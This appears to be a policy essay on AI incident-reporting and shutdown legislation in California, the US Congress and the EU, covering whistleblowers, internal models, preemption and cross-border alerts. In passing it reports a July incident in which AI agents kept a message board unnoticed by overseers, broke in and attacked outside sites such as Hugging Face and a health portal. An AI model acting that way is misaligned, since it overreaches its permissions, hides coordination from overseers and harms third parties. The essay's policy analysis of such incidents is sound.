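Under a reporting duty, a company discloses only what it decides is reportable. Employees can disclose the rest, including alarms that managers dismissed. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board two weeks before the break-in.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, the Governor of California (2026) says, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who found the message board by chance might have met neither condition. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

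Neither the FRONTIER Act nor H.R. 9917 would protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a company's employees, report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop the company from firing an employee if it found out. Legislators could easily fix this by protecting anyone, including contractors, who in good faith reports an unauthorised action by an agent.

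### Models that are not for sale

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The July attack supports this argument, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

LawAI thinks OpenAI's internal model could not have triggered the EU's reporting duty on its own. The duty probably applied because GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale on 9 July, two days before the break-in. If OpenAI had used only the internal model, or delayed Sol's release, the AI Office might have had no right to a report.

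Developers can reasonably object to rules on internal models, because research involves many failures that affect nobody else and reports about unreleased models could expose trade secrets. A reporting duty limited to agents that affect outsiders or defeat safeguards would exempt most of this research. LawAI proposes a similar rule for the EU, under which reporting would apply to internal models that have a substantial impact there.

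SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, a developer that does less assessment will have less to report. The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries and improve on SB 53 by allowing a licensed assessor to check the largest developers' work.

### Orders to shut a model down

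A power to shut down models could also reveal evidence, since an official has to explain why an order is necessary. H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act differ in how much explanation they require and how a company could challenge an order.

| | H.R. 9917 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
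| How long it lasts | No stated limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one |
| First appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours | A hearing, if the company applies within 10 days |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

Lieu says his bill is needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But an administration could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Under H.R. 9917, an appeal would not pause the order, and the Secretary could reject the appeal by not answering within five days. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but its product might be offline in the meantime.

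A recent dispute makes this worry hard to dismiss. In March 2026 the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to LawAI, a federal judge in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. In a separate case, the appeals court in Washington, which would also review shutdown orders under H.R. 9917, upheld the exclusion under another statute. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

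But an order that waited for an appeal would often come too late. The attack on Hugging Face took less time than the Secretary would be allowed for answering a petition. The FRONTIER Act balances the two concerns better. Its orders would take effect immediately but would expire, and the Secretary would have to prove the case at a hearing and publish the reasons for a final order. The bill would also bar every other official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would not have protected Anthropic in March, because the Department of Defense acted on different grounds.

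Because of the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold, an official could not use the Act against agents like those of July unless their conduct pointed to an imminent catastrophe.

### Do the rules favour large companies?

The AI industry was divided over SB 53. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was "proud to have supported this bill", while OpenAI did not endorse it, according to Fortune (2025). Critics see such support as self-interested, because a rich company can afford paperwork that would burden a smaller rival. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture" strategy.

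Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers in the highest tier would need a licensed assessor, but smaller companies that train a frontier model would still have to report incidents. SB 53 also requires these smaller companies to report, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The thresholds may exempt too much. LawAI notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether the research model behind the July attack passed the 10^26 threshold. As training becomes more efficient, models below that threshold will match today's best. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. A simple report costs little, so legislators could apply that duty widely and keep the expensive audits for the largest companies.

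### States against the federal government

Developers would prefer one set of rules to a different set in each state. Clark praised SB 53 but said federal standards were still important to avoid a patchwork. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that sought to override state AI laws. In *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025), Newsom responded that California was protecting the public while leading in technology.

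The FRONTIER Act would limit state laws on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are most of what California would use to find rogue behaviour. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an earlier draft by the same sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group still complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The limits in the bill that Obernolte introduced in July have no end date. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the rules.

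Congress has not yet set the federal standard that would justify this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that in September California's governor ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills the Legislature had not yet passed.

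Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Becerra could call a special session, which would let new laws take effect immediately.

SB 53 already lets developers avoid duplicate reports. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but breaks California law if it does so and fails to meet that standard. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore bind a company that chose it. This seems a better model than pre-emption while the federal rules are unfinished, because a company would send one report and the state would keep its power to enforce.

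### Alerts across borders

An agent's victim is often in another country. AISI's agents in Britain targeted developers on an American website, and OpenAI's reached an Australian health portal. A national reporting duty doesn't help a foreign victim unless the authority that receives the report passes it on.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text sets no common risk limits or deadlines. Without a deadline, a signatory could wait a month before sharing an alert and still keep its promise.

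The EU has a firmer basis for sharing incident information. According to LawAI, the AI Act allows European regulators to pass it to their American counterparts. After an attack like July's, American officials could in principle get information from European regulators that an American company had no clear duty to report to them.
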